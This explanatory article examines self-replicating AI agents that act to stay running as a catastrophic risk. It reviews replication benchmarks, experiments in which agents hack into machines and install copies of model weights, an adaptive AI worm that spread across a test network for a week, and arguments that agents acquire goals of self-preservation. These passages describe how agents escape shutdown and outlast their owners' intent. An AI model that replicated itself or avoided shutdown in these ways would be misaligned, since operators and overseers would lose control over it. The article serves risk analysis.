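# Self-Replicating AI Agents That Act to Survive, as a Source of Catastrophic Risk

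## What a self-replicating, survival-seeking AI agent is

A self-replicating AI agent is software, built around a trained AI model, that can set up more running copies of itself. Some AI safety researchers regard such agents as a possible source of catastrophe. They reason that a population of copies could spread faster than people shut it down, and could do great damage just by doing what keeps it running. This is a threat model, an account of how a harm could come about that is detailed enough for others to check each step. Unlike the familiar worries about computer viruses and AI weapons, it does not require anyone to want the damage.

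In an imagined case, a man who sells second-hand bicycle parts online installs an AI agent and tells it to keep the shop running. He gives it the password to his hosting account and lets it spend the shop's takings. One weekend the hosting company has an outage. The agent rents a second server from a different company, copies itself there and starts the copy, so that either can take over if the other fails. Some months later the man takes a full-time job and stops reading the agent's messages, but he never tells the agents to stop. Sales still cover the rent, and the two agents go on answering customers and renewing the servers, though nobody told them to continue after their owner lost interest in the shop. When one server lapses, the agent on the other sets up a replacement.

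### What the agent consists of, and who pays for it

The agent is built around a *model*, a program that turns an input, such as a customer's e-mail, into an output, such as a reply. Engineers train a model rather than writing its rules by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that training adjusts the strengths of the connections in a network until the network does well on its examples. Those strengths are numbers called *weights*. For practical purposes, the file that holds them is the model, because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download and run.

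A model on its own only produces output. To send a refund or rent a server, it needs a *harness* (also called a "scaffold"), the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four parts: a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes the result; tools for perceiving and changing its surroundings; a way of deciding what the model has in view at each step; and controls, such as limits or checks, that work whether or not the model obeys instructions. In the bicycle shop, the harness passes a complaint to the model, the model's output names an action, and the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model to start the next step. The word "agent" refers to the model and harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats a test of an agent as a test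 of both.

What an agent must copy to replicate itself depends on where its model runs. If the shop's agent uses an open-weight model, it can copy the weights along with the harness, and the copy then depends on no AI company. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication in this strict sense, as deploying a complete working replica, with weights, code and the software environment they need, without human supervision. If the agent instead buys its model's output from a company over the internet, it need only copy the harness's files and let the copy send requests to the same company. The essay *personality self replicators* points out that text files of around 50 kilobytes give agents made with OpenClaw, a popular harness, their particular character, whereas the weights of a large model can fill hundreds of gigabytes. In its harmless example, which is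 close to the bicycle shop, an owner tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server, and the agent sets to work with her account while she sleeps. This smaller kind of copy is easy to move, but it stops working if the company supplying the model closes the account.

Both kinds count as *self-replication* in the broad sense, which means that an agent sets up another running agent that can do the same in turn. Running a trained model to produce output is called *inference*, and it uses computing power every time, usually on specialised chips. A second copy of the shop's agent, working as hard as the first, therefore roughly doubles the computing bill. An ordinary computer virus, by contrast, can sit on a stranger's laptop and use so little computing power that the owner never notices.

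Somebody has to pay that bill, whether the owner, the customers or a victim whose machines the agent is using without permission. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs as inference, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and the waste from failed attempts. It discusses agents that cover these costs from their own earnings and so might keep running after an operator "loses interest or disappears". *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, considers agents that hold their own money on a blockchain. It observes that such an agent can only go bankrupt, not die in the usual sense, and that anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, starts it again.

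### Learning, copying and acting to keep running

The agents in this threat model learn, copy themselves and act to stay in operation. Ordinary software already does each of these separately.

A *worm* is a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself, without human help. An ordinary worm does not learn. It follows the instructions its author wrote, and it cannot find another way in once the owners of the machines close the security hole it depends on. A backup script that restores a crashed server, including its own file, keeps itself running in a sense, but it does not learn either, and it does not multiply, because the restored copy replaces the lost one. A chatbot can ask its user not to switch it off because its training included a great deal of human writing in which people and fictional characters plead for their lives. If it has no tools, it can do nothing more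 to prevent the user from closing the window and stopping the program.

The weights of a deployed model usually stay fixed while the agent runs, but the agent has learned in the sense that its abilities come from training. It can also continue to adapt by keeping notes on what failed, rewriting parts of its harness or, given enough money and computing power, training its model further. In practice, this learning distinguishes the agent from the worm. When one hosting company bars the agent, it may find another, even though no programmer foresaw the problem.

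A *survival-oriented goal* is any aim or disposition that makes an agent act to keep itself or its copies running. The term doesn't imply that the agent fears death. The shop's agent has such a goal because it can't answer customers unless it or a copy is running. Staying on is therefore an *instrumental goal*, one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. A developer could also give an agent a survival-oriented goal directly, or such goals could become common because agents that have them leave more copies.

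Researchers who review the evidence also treat copying and self-preservation separately. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and graded the evidence for each of eight properties. They graded autonomous replication "speculative", because the two studies they had on it gave conflicting evidence, and self-preservation "weakly plausible". The grades describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely each property is.

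### Where the idea comes from

In lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could reproduce itself. He imagined a machine in a stockroom of spare parts, with its instructions on a memory tape. The machine follows the tape to collect parts and assemble a second machine, then copies the tape into it. Without that last step, the second machine would have no instructions to follow. Because the tape is passed down separately from the machine, a change in the tape can reach every later generation, so a line of such machines could evolve and grow more complicated. Von Neumann worked this out before biologists knew the structure of DNA, which a cell also both reads and copies. Software avoids most of his engineering problem, because a program needs no spare parts and one command can duplicate a file. The main difficulty is finding and paying for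 a computer to run the copy.

The modern discussion took its vocabulary from a 2023 report by the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group; the team later became the independent organisation METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, introduced the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* (ARA) for a cluster of abilities. On their definition a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, on its own:

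- make money, for example by freelance work or by crime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try another.

The team deliberately left escape from a developer's control off the list. The weights might be stolen or leaked anyway, and the team wanted a standard that would still help assess the danger in that case. They were concerned that once a system can proliferate outside human control, it is hard to put an upper limit on what it might do. One would have to consider what it could achieve with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies.

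To see how near this was, the team built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude, the leading models at the time, and gave each agent 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to installing an open-weight model on a rented server and retraining another model to handle longer texts. The team judged all of them easier than ARA. Over 48 runs, the agents finished only the easiest tasks. They often produced a sensible plan, then failed at the first serious obstacle. The team concluded that the agents were "far from capable of ARA", but warned that the tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models. That warning was justified. According to Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the research group Palisade has since found that models can copy themselves onto other machines without human help.

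Later definitions differ slightly. *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides autonomous replication into obtaining the weights, installing copies on new machines, obtaining resources, and persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control. Unlike the 2023 list, it includes the theft of weights and has no separate heading for adaptation. It also tests whether a copy can make a further copy. Bengio and colleagues define ARA more loosely as the ability to create or maintain "copies or variants" in various circumstances. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a system "can replicate" simply because they define replication differently.

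The 2023 tests also show a distinction that much of the later evidence depends on, between a system's *capability*, which is what it can do when told to, and its *propensity*, which is what it tends to do without being told. The models had been trained to refuse some requests, and in one long run the agent refused ten times, at about 6% of its steps. The human overseers overrode the refusals because they wanted to measure capability. A model that copies itself perfectly on request may never do so otherwise, while another may make clumsy attempts unprompted. Bengio and colleagues add that harm also needs an opportunity, which depends on where people deploy the system and what access and permissions they give it. The bicycle seller provided that opportunity by giving the agent a password and a budget.

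### The argument in five premises

The case for regarding such agents as a catastrophic risk comes down to five claims:

1. An AI agent can copy itself to other machines and run the copies.
2. It will behave in ways that keep it, or its copies, running.
3. People will build such agents, or such agents will arise without anyone's planning them.
4. The agents will make copies faster than people remove them.
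5. The ordinary operation of the resulting population will do catastrophic harm that nobody intended.

The argument needs all five conditions. Without the second, the copies are a large computer service that shuts down when its operator chooses. Without the third, they stay in the laboratory. The fourth concerns rates, which matter much more than the starting number of copies. Ten thousand copies will dwindle if people shut each one down, on average, before it has produced a successor, but even two will multiply if people act more slowly than that. Qu and colleagues write this condition as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$, where the first term is the rate at which new working copies appear and the second is the rate at which people take copies down.

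The fifth premise is needed because a population can spread without doing much harm. AISI describes the possible consequences of autonomous replication as ranging from a minor annoyance, like a bad spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. A catastrophe is something worse, such as deaths on a very large scale or the long failure of services that whole countries depend on.

The argument needs all five premises, so its conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable premise, and it will usually be less. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about 33%, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Each estimate has to assume the earlier premises because the premises are not independent. For example, an agent with a strong disposition to keep running would probably be harder to remove, so accepting the second premise should raise one's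 estimate of the fourth. Someone who rejects this argument could still think AI is dangerous for other reasons.

The premises concern what agents do, not whether they are conscious. Bengio and colleagues likewise define ARA and the related capabilities by observable outputs and their effects. An agent doesn't need to hate anyone, or even represent people as an obstacle; the agents in the bicycle shop were following instructions. The skills on the 2023 list are those of a competent freelancer who can also administer a server, but agents with only those skills could still matter in large numbers. Kinniment and colleagues give the examples of blackmail and paying people to commit crimes, which don't require great ingenuity and which a large population of copies could carry out on a scale that no human gang could match.

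## How an AI agent can copy itself, and how well it does so in tests

The first premise is that an AI agent can copy itself to other machines and run the copies there. Several research groups observed agents doing this in laboratories in 2026. Their results are easy to misread because some agents copied the model they were running on, while others copied a different model. Which model is copied determines what the copy needs to run and who can stop it.

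### What moves to the new machine

The most complete copy includes the weights. The agent has to get them onto a new machine, install the software that runs them, start the model and connect a harness to it. The machine needs enough disk space and, for all but the smallest models, one or more *GPUs*, the specialised chips that do most inference. To stop such copies, someone has to find each machine and wipe it, unplug it or stop paying for it. The drawback is the size of the weights. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents copied about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than two million times the size of the text files that give an OpenClaw agent its character.

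An agent that buys its model's output from a provider need only copy its harness and instructions, so the bicycle shop's agent could run its second copy on the cheapest server it can rent. If every copy uses the same account, the provider can stop them all at once by closing that account. Copies with separate accounts are harder to stop, because the provider first has to tell them apart from its ordinary customers.

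The smallest copy of an agent is the text of its instructions and notes. A person or the agent itself can load that text into another harness that runs another model, and the result may continue the task in much the same way. No company can revoke a text file, so such an agent can outlive any particular account. But the new model has to follow the instructions, and models differ a good deal in how often they do. When Air and colleagues told two closed models to break into a test machine and install a copy there, GPT-5.4 refused in 56% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 10%. An agent copied as text could therefore end up on a model that refuses to continue.

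Text can also spread between agents that belong to other people. Air and colleagues mention an experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a passage of text passed from one application to the next, using the language model each application already relied on. Such text needs no new server, but the applications' makers can try to filter it out, as e-mail companies filter spam.

Every copy relies on computers and software that the agent did not make. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that this can still count as self-replication, because no known organism makes everything it needs to reproduce either. A virus takes its building blocks and copying machinery from the cell it infects, and people need a mate and nutrients that their bodies cannot make. Hintze instead requires that the offspring be able to reproduce in turn, which is also the condition in the broad definition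 of self-replication. The dependence still matters to the threat model because people might withhold the things a copy needs.

### Tests before 2026

AISI's RepliBench, from 2025, tests the parts of self-replication one at a time. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 families and gave them to five leading models. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the families. AISI found that the models were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for instance through the website of a company that rents servers, but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly. AISI also warned that a model might succeed at every part and still fail at the whole, which is plausible because one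 mistake can end a long attempt.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication in an easier form and reached a much more alarming conclusion. They gave each agent direct access to the place where its copy would run, so it had to start a second working instance of itself but did not have to rent or break into anything. In December 2024, an agent built on the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of its trials, and one built on Qwen2.5 72B succeeded in nine out of ten. (The numbers in these names give a model's size in billions of *parameters*, or weights.) In March 2025, the team reported that 11 of 32 systems could do it, including one with only 14 billion parameters.

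The Fudan team announced that AI had passed a "red line". Its task took about 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which models already did well, and the team ran few trials. The two groups therefore disagreed more about how much of the job an agent must do by itself to count as self-replicating than about what the models could do. SOCK, another benchmark from 2025, partly addressed this by scoring models separately on making a running copy and on keeping copies going in different computing environments.

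Success rates in self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI figures cited by Air and colleagues.

### Breaking in and copying the weights

In a study published by the research group Palisade in May 2026, Air and colleagues tested whether an agent could complete the whole sequence, including breaking into a machine it had not been given access to. They set up two isolated environments that behaved like separate computers on a network. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a web application with a weakness the team had planted. The team instructed the agent to break in, find login details and install a complete copy of the model and harness, then let it work without human help. Across more than 1,000 runs, they used four classes of weakness that are common in real web applications, with one weakness per target. They counted a run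 as a success if the newly installed model answered requests.

The main results come from attacks on the first target:

| Model running the agent | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
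| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
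| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues quote the rates without refusals, which is the right choice for measuring capability because an agent that refuses may still be able to replicate. Someone who simply asked one of these models to replicate would get results closer to the last column. But refusals offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

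Breaking in was easier than getting a copy to run. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.5 started the software for the new model in 26 runs, but the model answered in only six of them. The rise to 81% with Opus 4.6, nine months after Opus 4, thus came mostly from getting better at the patient work of moving a very large file and making unreliable software run on an unfamiliar machine. The larger Qwen model failed at an earlier stage. It took control in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but it then had to hand over to a second agent that would do the copying, and often that agent never started or never found the weights. The copy worked in all nine runs in which the weights arrived.

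Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, but they may not be equally good at this task. GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent and copied the weights of the 122-billion-parameter model, whereas Qwen split the work between two agents and copied a much smaller file. The samples are also small (12 successes in 36 runs and 16 in 48), so either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. Still, it is remarkable that a 27-billion-parameter model can do the task at all. It runs on a single GPU that rents for one or two dollars an hour, or very roughly a thousand dollars a month. The bicycle shop might not earn enough to cover that rent, but a slightly bigger business would.

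To test whether copies could make further copies, the team saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it to attack a new target with a different weakness. Qwen3.5-122B completed this second step in 9% of runs and a third step in 6%, excluding refusals. With one try at each step, the chance of a chain of three copies is about one in a thousand (19% for the first step × 9% × 6%).

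An agent that fails to copy itself can usually try again, however. At a 19% success rate, it needs a little over five attempts on average to make one working copy, and at 6% about 17. This assumes that it can find enough targets and that one failure does not make the next more likely. A low success rate therefore slows a population's growth but does not necessarily prevent it.

Air and colleagues also ran one demonstration outside the laboratory set-up. They started an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, gave it a single set of instructions, and did not intervene again. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States. That copy then copied itself to a machine in Finland, and the next copy did the same to one in India, with a different weakness exploited at each step. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, after which the team stopped the experiment with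 the last copy still working. The team had prepared the route, so each machine already contained the address of the next one. This single demonstration shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed.

Outside experts were more cautious than news headlines about the study. According to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, they pointed out that the researchers had told the models to replicate, given them the tools and directed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. These points are correct, and Air and colleagues acknowledge further limitations. The targets had none of the usual layers of defence and stored login details in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The agents also did not have to search the internet for targets, and the researchers think that finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable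 and equipped with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle to replication in the wild.

These objections make the success rates useless for forecasting how fast such an agent would spread by breaking into strangers' computers. They do not affect the finding that an agent with control of a suitable machine can install a working copy there. An agent can get that control legally by renting a machine, as the one in the bicycle shop did. The objection that the agents were following orders is about whether agents would copy themselves without being told to, so it applies to the second premise and not the first.

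### When the copy runs on a different model

The most impressive result in the Palisade study, 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, is also the hardest to interpret, because it is unclear whether Claude replicated itself. Claude is a closed model, and the agent had no access to its own weights, which stay on computers its developer controls. Air and colleagues had it install Qwen3.5-122B instead. They offer the result as a rough ceiling on how well open-weight models will do once they have nearly caught up with the leading closed ones.

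Claude did not replicate itself under the strict definition, which requires a complete replica with the same weights. The broad definition requires only that the new agent can replicate in turn, so the two agents can use different models as long as they share the task. If Claude installs Qwen and gives it no instructions, it has only set up software on a server, which engineers ask such agents to do every day. If it also installs the harness and passes on the instruction to make further copies, the new agent can continue replicating.

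The installed model must also be able to copy itself. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 19% of its own runs, so a copy that Claude installs would have a fair chance of making further copies. A much weaker model could not do this, however well it answered questions, and Hintze would not count it as viable offspring. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new model answered, and reported chains of copies only for agents that ran on Qwen from the start. Claude's 81% success rate therefore measures how often it installed a model that could potentially copy itself. The tests did not measure how often the installed model would go on to do so.

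So an agent built on a closed model can replicate in the broad sense, though its first copy is less capable. From the second generation on, this is ordinary replication, because Qwen is copying Qwen. The *lineage*, meaning an agent and all the copies descended from it, would no longer depend on Anthropic, so Anthropic could no longer stop it by closing an account. For the threat model, this independence matters more than whether the first step is called replication.

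Such an agent can install a ready-made open-weight model in an hour or less, but the alternatives are much harder. To steal its own weights, it would have to get them out of its developer's systems and then find somewhere to run them. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that some leading models may have more than five trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as the Qwen model in these tests, and that models of this size have to run in data centres. The agent could also train a successor on its own output. Hintze tried a version of this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models available. The child learned to reproduce the short program for making further children almost exactly, but it acquired only part of its parent's knowledge, and the training required billions of words or word fragments and days of GPU time.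 Hintze considers the method technically and economically out of reach for large models at present.

### A worm that ran for a week

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) studied a population of copies over a longer time. They built a worm around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. They released it from a single machine into an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small internet-connected devices. The worm had no advance knowledge of the network's layout or weak points. The team did 15 runs, each lasting seven days with no human involvement.

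On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and set up running copies of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The results varied by about three machines either way from run to run. The copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, with each generation made by the one before. These repeated trials are much better evidence of sustained reproduction than a chain of three.

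The worm also combined two of the forms of copying. It copied the weights to machines with a suitable GPU, which could then run the model themselves, while other machines received only the harness. The harness sent its requests to a copy on one of the GPU machines. Because the requests didn't go to an AI company, there was no account for anyone to close. If one GPU machine dropped out, the requests went to another.

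Unlike an ordinary worm, this one could also find new ways in. While running, it read public security notices and used them to exploit three flaws disclosed only in 2026, after its model's training had ended. Several times it also rewrote parts of its own code after a failure, although the team had not told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues took this as a reason to put all their containment measures outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not reach them.

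The test network nevertheless favored the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, a density the paper calls artificial, and no software defended against intruders. At the start, the worm ran its inference on GPU machines outside the network, which it was assumed to have captured earlier. A real office network would contain many well-maintained machines between the vulnerable ones, and possibly a security team. The experiment therefore does not show how far the worm would spread in such a network, and the paper gives no estimate. The fourth premise covers how a spreading population would fare against people trying to remove it.

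Much of the success also came from the harness. Other researchers had found that models of this size were poor at such work because they lose track of what they have already tried and make errors in code. To compensate, Guan and colleagues built a program that divided the work into stages, kept the notes in order and supplied expert guidance when it became relevant. The bicycle shop's agent has no such program and would probably do much worse. But a harness is software, so once somebody has written a good one, every copy of the agent can include it with almost no extra effort, and the model no longer has to supply the expertise built into it.

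The paper on the worm describes each single attempt as fragile. The worm got as far as it did because there were many copies and they kept returning to difficult targets until something worked. The low success rates per attempt in the Palisade study should therefore not be too reassuring, since many mediocre agents can do what one of them usually cannot when success takes persistence more than brilliance.

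### Copying onto cheap devices

In both studies, the model ran on GPUs of the kind found in data centres and research clusters. These GPUs are fairly scarce, and their owners tend to notice when somebody else is using them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a self-replicating agent could run instead on devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. Zhou and Freeman work at Anthropic, which published their results in October.

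The evidence comes from separate experiments. In one, an agent built on a model with nine billion parameters had to get inference running on nine types of cheap hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B and installed a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, according to *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a summary by the security company Red Code. Nolan reports that when agents left notes for later copies, success at this task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, so later generations can get better at copying without any change to their weights. Advice from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 made no measurable difference.

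In another experiment, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android television boxes, costing about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model worked but produced only 0.39 *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a reply of a thousand tokens takes about 43 minutes.

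The test of actual spreading used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. A worm started on one of them and had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman write that models stronger than GLM-5.2 can also complete it, and that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can carry out many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

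This result differs from that of the Palisade study, in which a model with 27 billion parameters did copy itself from end to end, because the tasks were very different. Palisade's agents moved between powerful servers, the kind of machine that software for running models was written for. A television box has little memory and an unusual processor, so the agent has to work out how to run a model on it at all. Small models could already replicate across data-centre machines under easy conditions in May, but they still failed to do so across household gadgets in October.

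Even a successful replicator of this sort would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect its numbers to take days to double. Their estimates in Red Code for preparing a device are 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with the larger Gemma model. By contrast, the agents in the Palisade study needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy.

The announcement drew sharp criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux and runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers' own test software launched the agents, the agents had instructions to spread, and the target machines required no login. Nolan reports that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it still did not support the headline. The Dispute Index lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of the technology news site *The Register*.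 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer's point about the missing login is fair, and Zhou and Freeman make it themselves when they call their result an upper bound on real-world success. It weakens any claim about how many devices such a worm would capture, although many cheap devices are badly protected. The test measured capability, so it doesn't matter that the agents were ordered to spread.

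The more damaging criticism is that GLM-5.2, the model directing the copying, was far too large for the imitated devices and ran on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would have stopped the worm, and a replicator without a data centre is supposed not to have that weakness. In the test with nine types of hardware, too, the agent installed a model other than its own. Zhou and Freeman have therefore shown that a model can run on cheap devices, that a small model can prepare such devices, and that a large model can spread across a network of them, but not that one agent can do all of this by itself. AISI's old warning about passing the parts applies fully here.

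### Whether small models have caught up

Zhou and Freeman predict that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small replicators that carry their own weights may become possible soon afterwards. They call this a rough estimate. It extrapolates from a trend in test scores, and completing a simplified test is easier than surviving on real devices.

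The closest later evidence is in Hintze's November 2026 paper, though he set a different task. He asked models to write a short program that trains a tiny language model to output the same program again. Each child model can therefore produce the next one, but can do nothing else. Five of nine leading models wrote a version that worked for at least two generations. So did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran on his own computers succeeded, but these were compressed and many were much smaller. Claude Opus 5.5's provider blocked the request with a content filter, even though the same model had written all the other programs for the study as Hintze's coding assistant.

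This result fits the prediction that models of around 30 billion parameters are close to the threshold for some kinds of replication, but does not confirm it. Writing one correct program requires coding skill, while copying an agent across a network of unfamiliar devices also requires keeping a long job on track through many small failures, which is where the small models in Anthropic's tests fell short. Repeating the eight-machine test with a newer small model, preferably one that runs on the devices it is spreading across, would check the prediction directly.

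## Why an agent would act to keep itself running

The second premise is that an agent will act to keep itself or its copies running. An agent that can copy itself may still do nothing when the rent on a server is due, and the copy running there is then lost. A population of agents lasts only if its members renew servers, replace lost copies and work around interruptions without a person prompting them each time.

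### Three sources of survival-oriented goals

A survival-oriented goal can come from an instruction, from the needs of some other task, or from selection.

An agent may act to keep itself running because someone gave it that goal. If it is told to "keep this service available", restarting itself after a crash is part of its job. Most people who give such an instruction have ordinary commercial reasons, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions that some people would do so because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity, and others because they might want to talk to something that seems more human.

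In the bicycle shop, the goal was instrumental: the owner never mentioned survival, but the agent had to be running to answer customers.

Selection can favor agents that keep themselves running even if no one told them to and their task doesn't require it. Suppose thousands of copies of an agent differ slightly in their notes and instructions, and some happen to renew their servers a week early. After a few years of outages and missed payments, most of the remaining copies will descend from the early renewers, even if renewing early never helped with the agents' task.

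An agent might renew its server for any of these reasons, but changing its circumstances can help an observer tell which one applies. If the goal was assigned, the behaviour should stop when the owner withdraws the instruction. If it was instrumental, the behaviour should stop when the agent's survival no longer helps the task, for instance because a reliable replacement has taken over the shop. An agent that still renews its server after both changes has a disposition to keep going. To find out whether selection produced that disposition, one would have to check whether less persistent relatives in the agent's lineage died out. Training on human writing could leave a similar disposition in a model that has never copied itself, which makes the experiments harder to interpret.

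### The instrumental argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for instrumental survival goals in 2008. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he argued that an efficient system with almost any goal would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gain resources and avoid being shut down, even if no programmer gave it these drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general idea *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different final goals (goals they pursue for their own sake) are likely to pursue some of the same things, because those things are useful for so many goals in so many situations. *Institutional AI* (2026) repeats the example of an agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, which would still have a reason to acquire more resources and remove threats to itself.

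Applied to survival, the argument has four steps, the last three of which follow the version that Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses its actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. For most goals and situations, the agent is more likely to succeed if it is still running.
3. So it will probably act to stay running.
4. Avoiding shutdown is one way to stay running, so it will probably do that too.

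Step 2 is hard to deny for ordinary tasks. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, puts it this way: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Step 3 is the weak point, because an agent won't necessarily do something just because it would help. The agent has to notice that it would help, and nothing else it cares about can outweigh the benefit. Thorstad points out that an agent can have many final goals at once, including respect for what people want. His dog would like to eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to because it prefers to. An agent could similarly want to keep running but prefer to stop when someone asks.

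The argument supports copying at least as well as it supports resisting shutdown. The bicycle seller's customers don't care which copy answers their e-mails, so a copy on another server can do the task as well as the original. Making a copy is also easier than fighting the owner, and an agent with a working copy elsewhere has less reason to resist being switched off. Someone who watches only for open resistance could therefore miss much of the behaviour that the second premise describes.

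### How often is staying on the better choice?

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects the reward that a *reward function* assigns to each state. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that if an agent can never leave the shutdown state, then for most reward functions the policy with the highest average reward avoids shutdown, because shutdown cuts off every other outcome.

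A simple example shows why. Suppose that shutdown leads to outcome A, while an agent that stays on can choose B, C or D. Suppose also that the agent's values for the four outcomes are independent random numbers from the same range, with no ties. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so the agent does best by staying on in 75% of cases. If staying on leaves $n$ outcomes open, the figure is $\frac{n}{n+1}$, or 99% for 99 outcomes.

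The 75% depends on several assumptions. It counts any advantage, however small. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and staying on lowers the value of B, C and D by 0.2, perhaps because the agent must pay for a server, staying on is worthwhile in only about 55% of cases. The agent must also be able to choose its outcome. If it will end up in B, C or D at random, it has to compare A with the average of the three, and then (for evenly spread values) staying on is better only half the time. The same is true if B, C and D are always worth the same as each other. In the toy case, therefore, staying on helps only because it gives the agent more choices later.

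The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow reached a similarly modest conclusion about agents with randomly selected desires. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that such agents are biased towards keeping their desires and towards choices that leave more choices open, but he put the odds that such an agent will choose what promotes its own survival at no better than even. *The Veto Variable* replies that many goals require an agent to operate for some time, and that stopping it early sets back any such goal by definition. This is true of the bicycle shop and of most jobs that people give to agents. But the argument does not establish how much an agent loses by stopping, so the paper concedes that the result is "an incentive, not a prediction".

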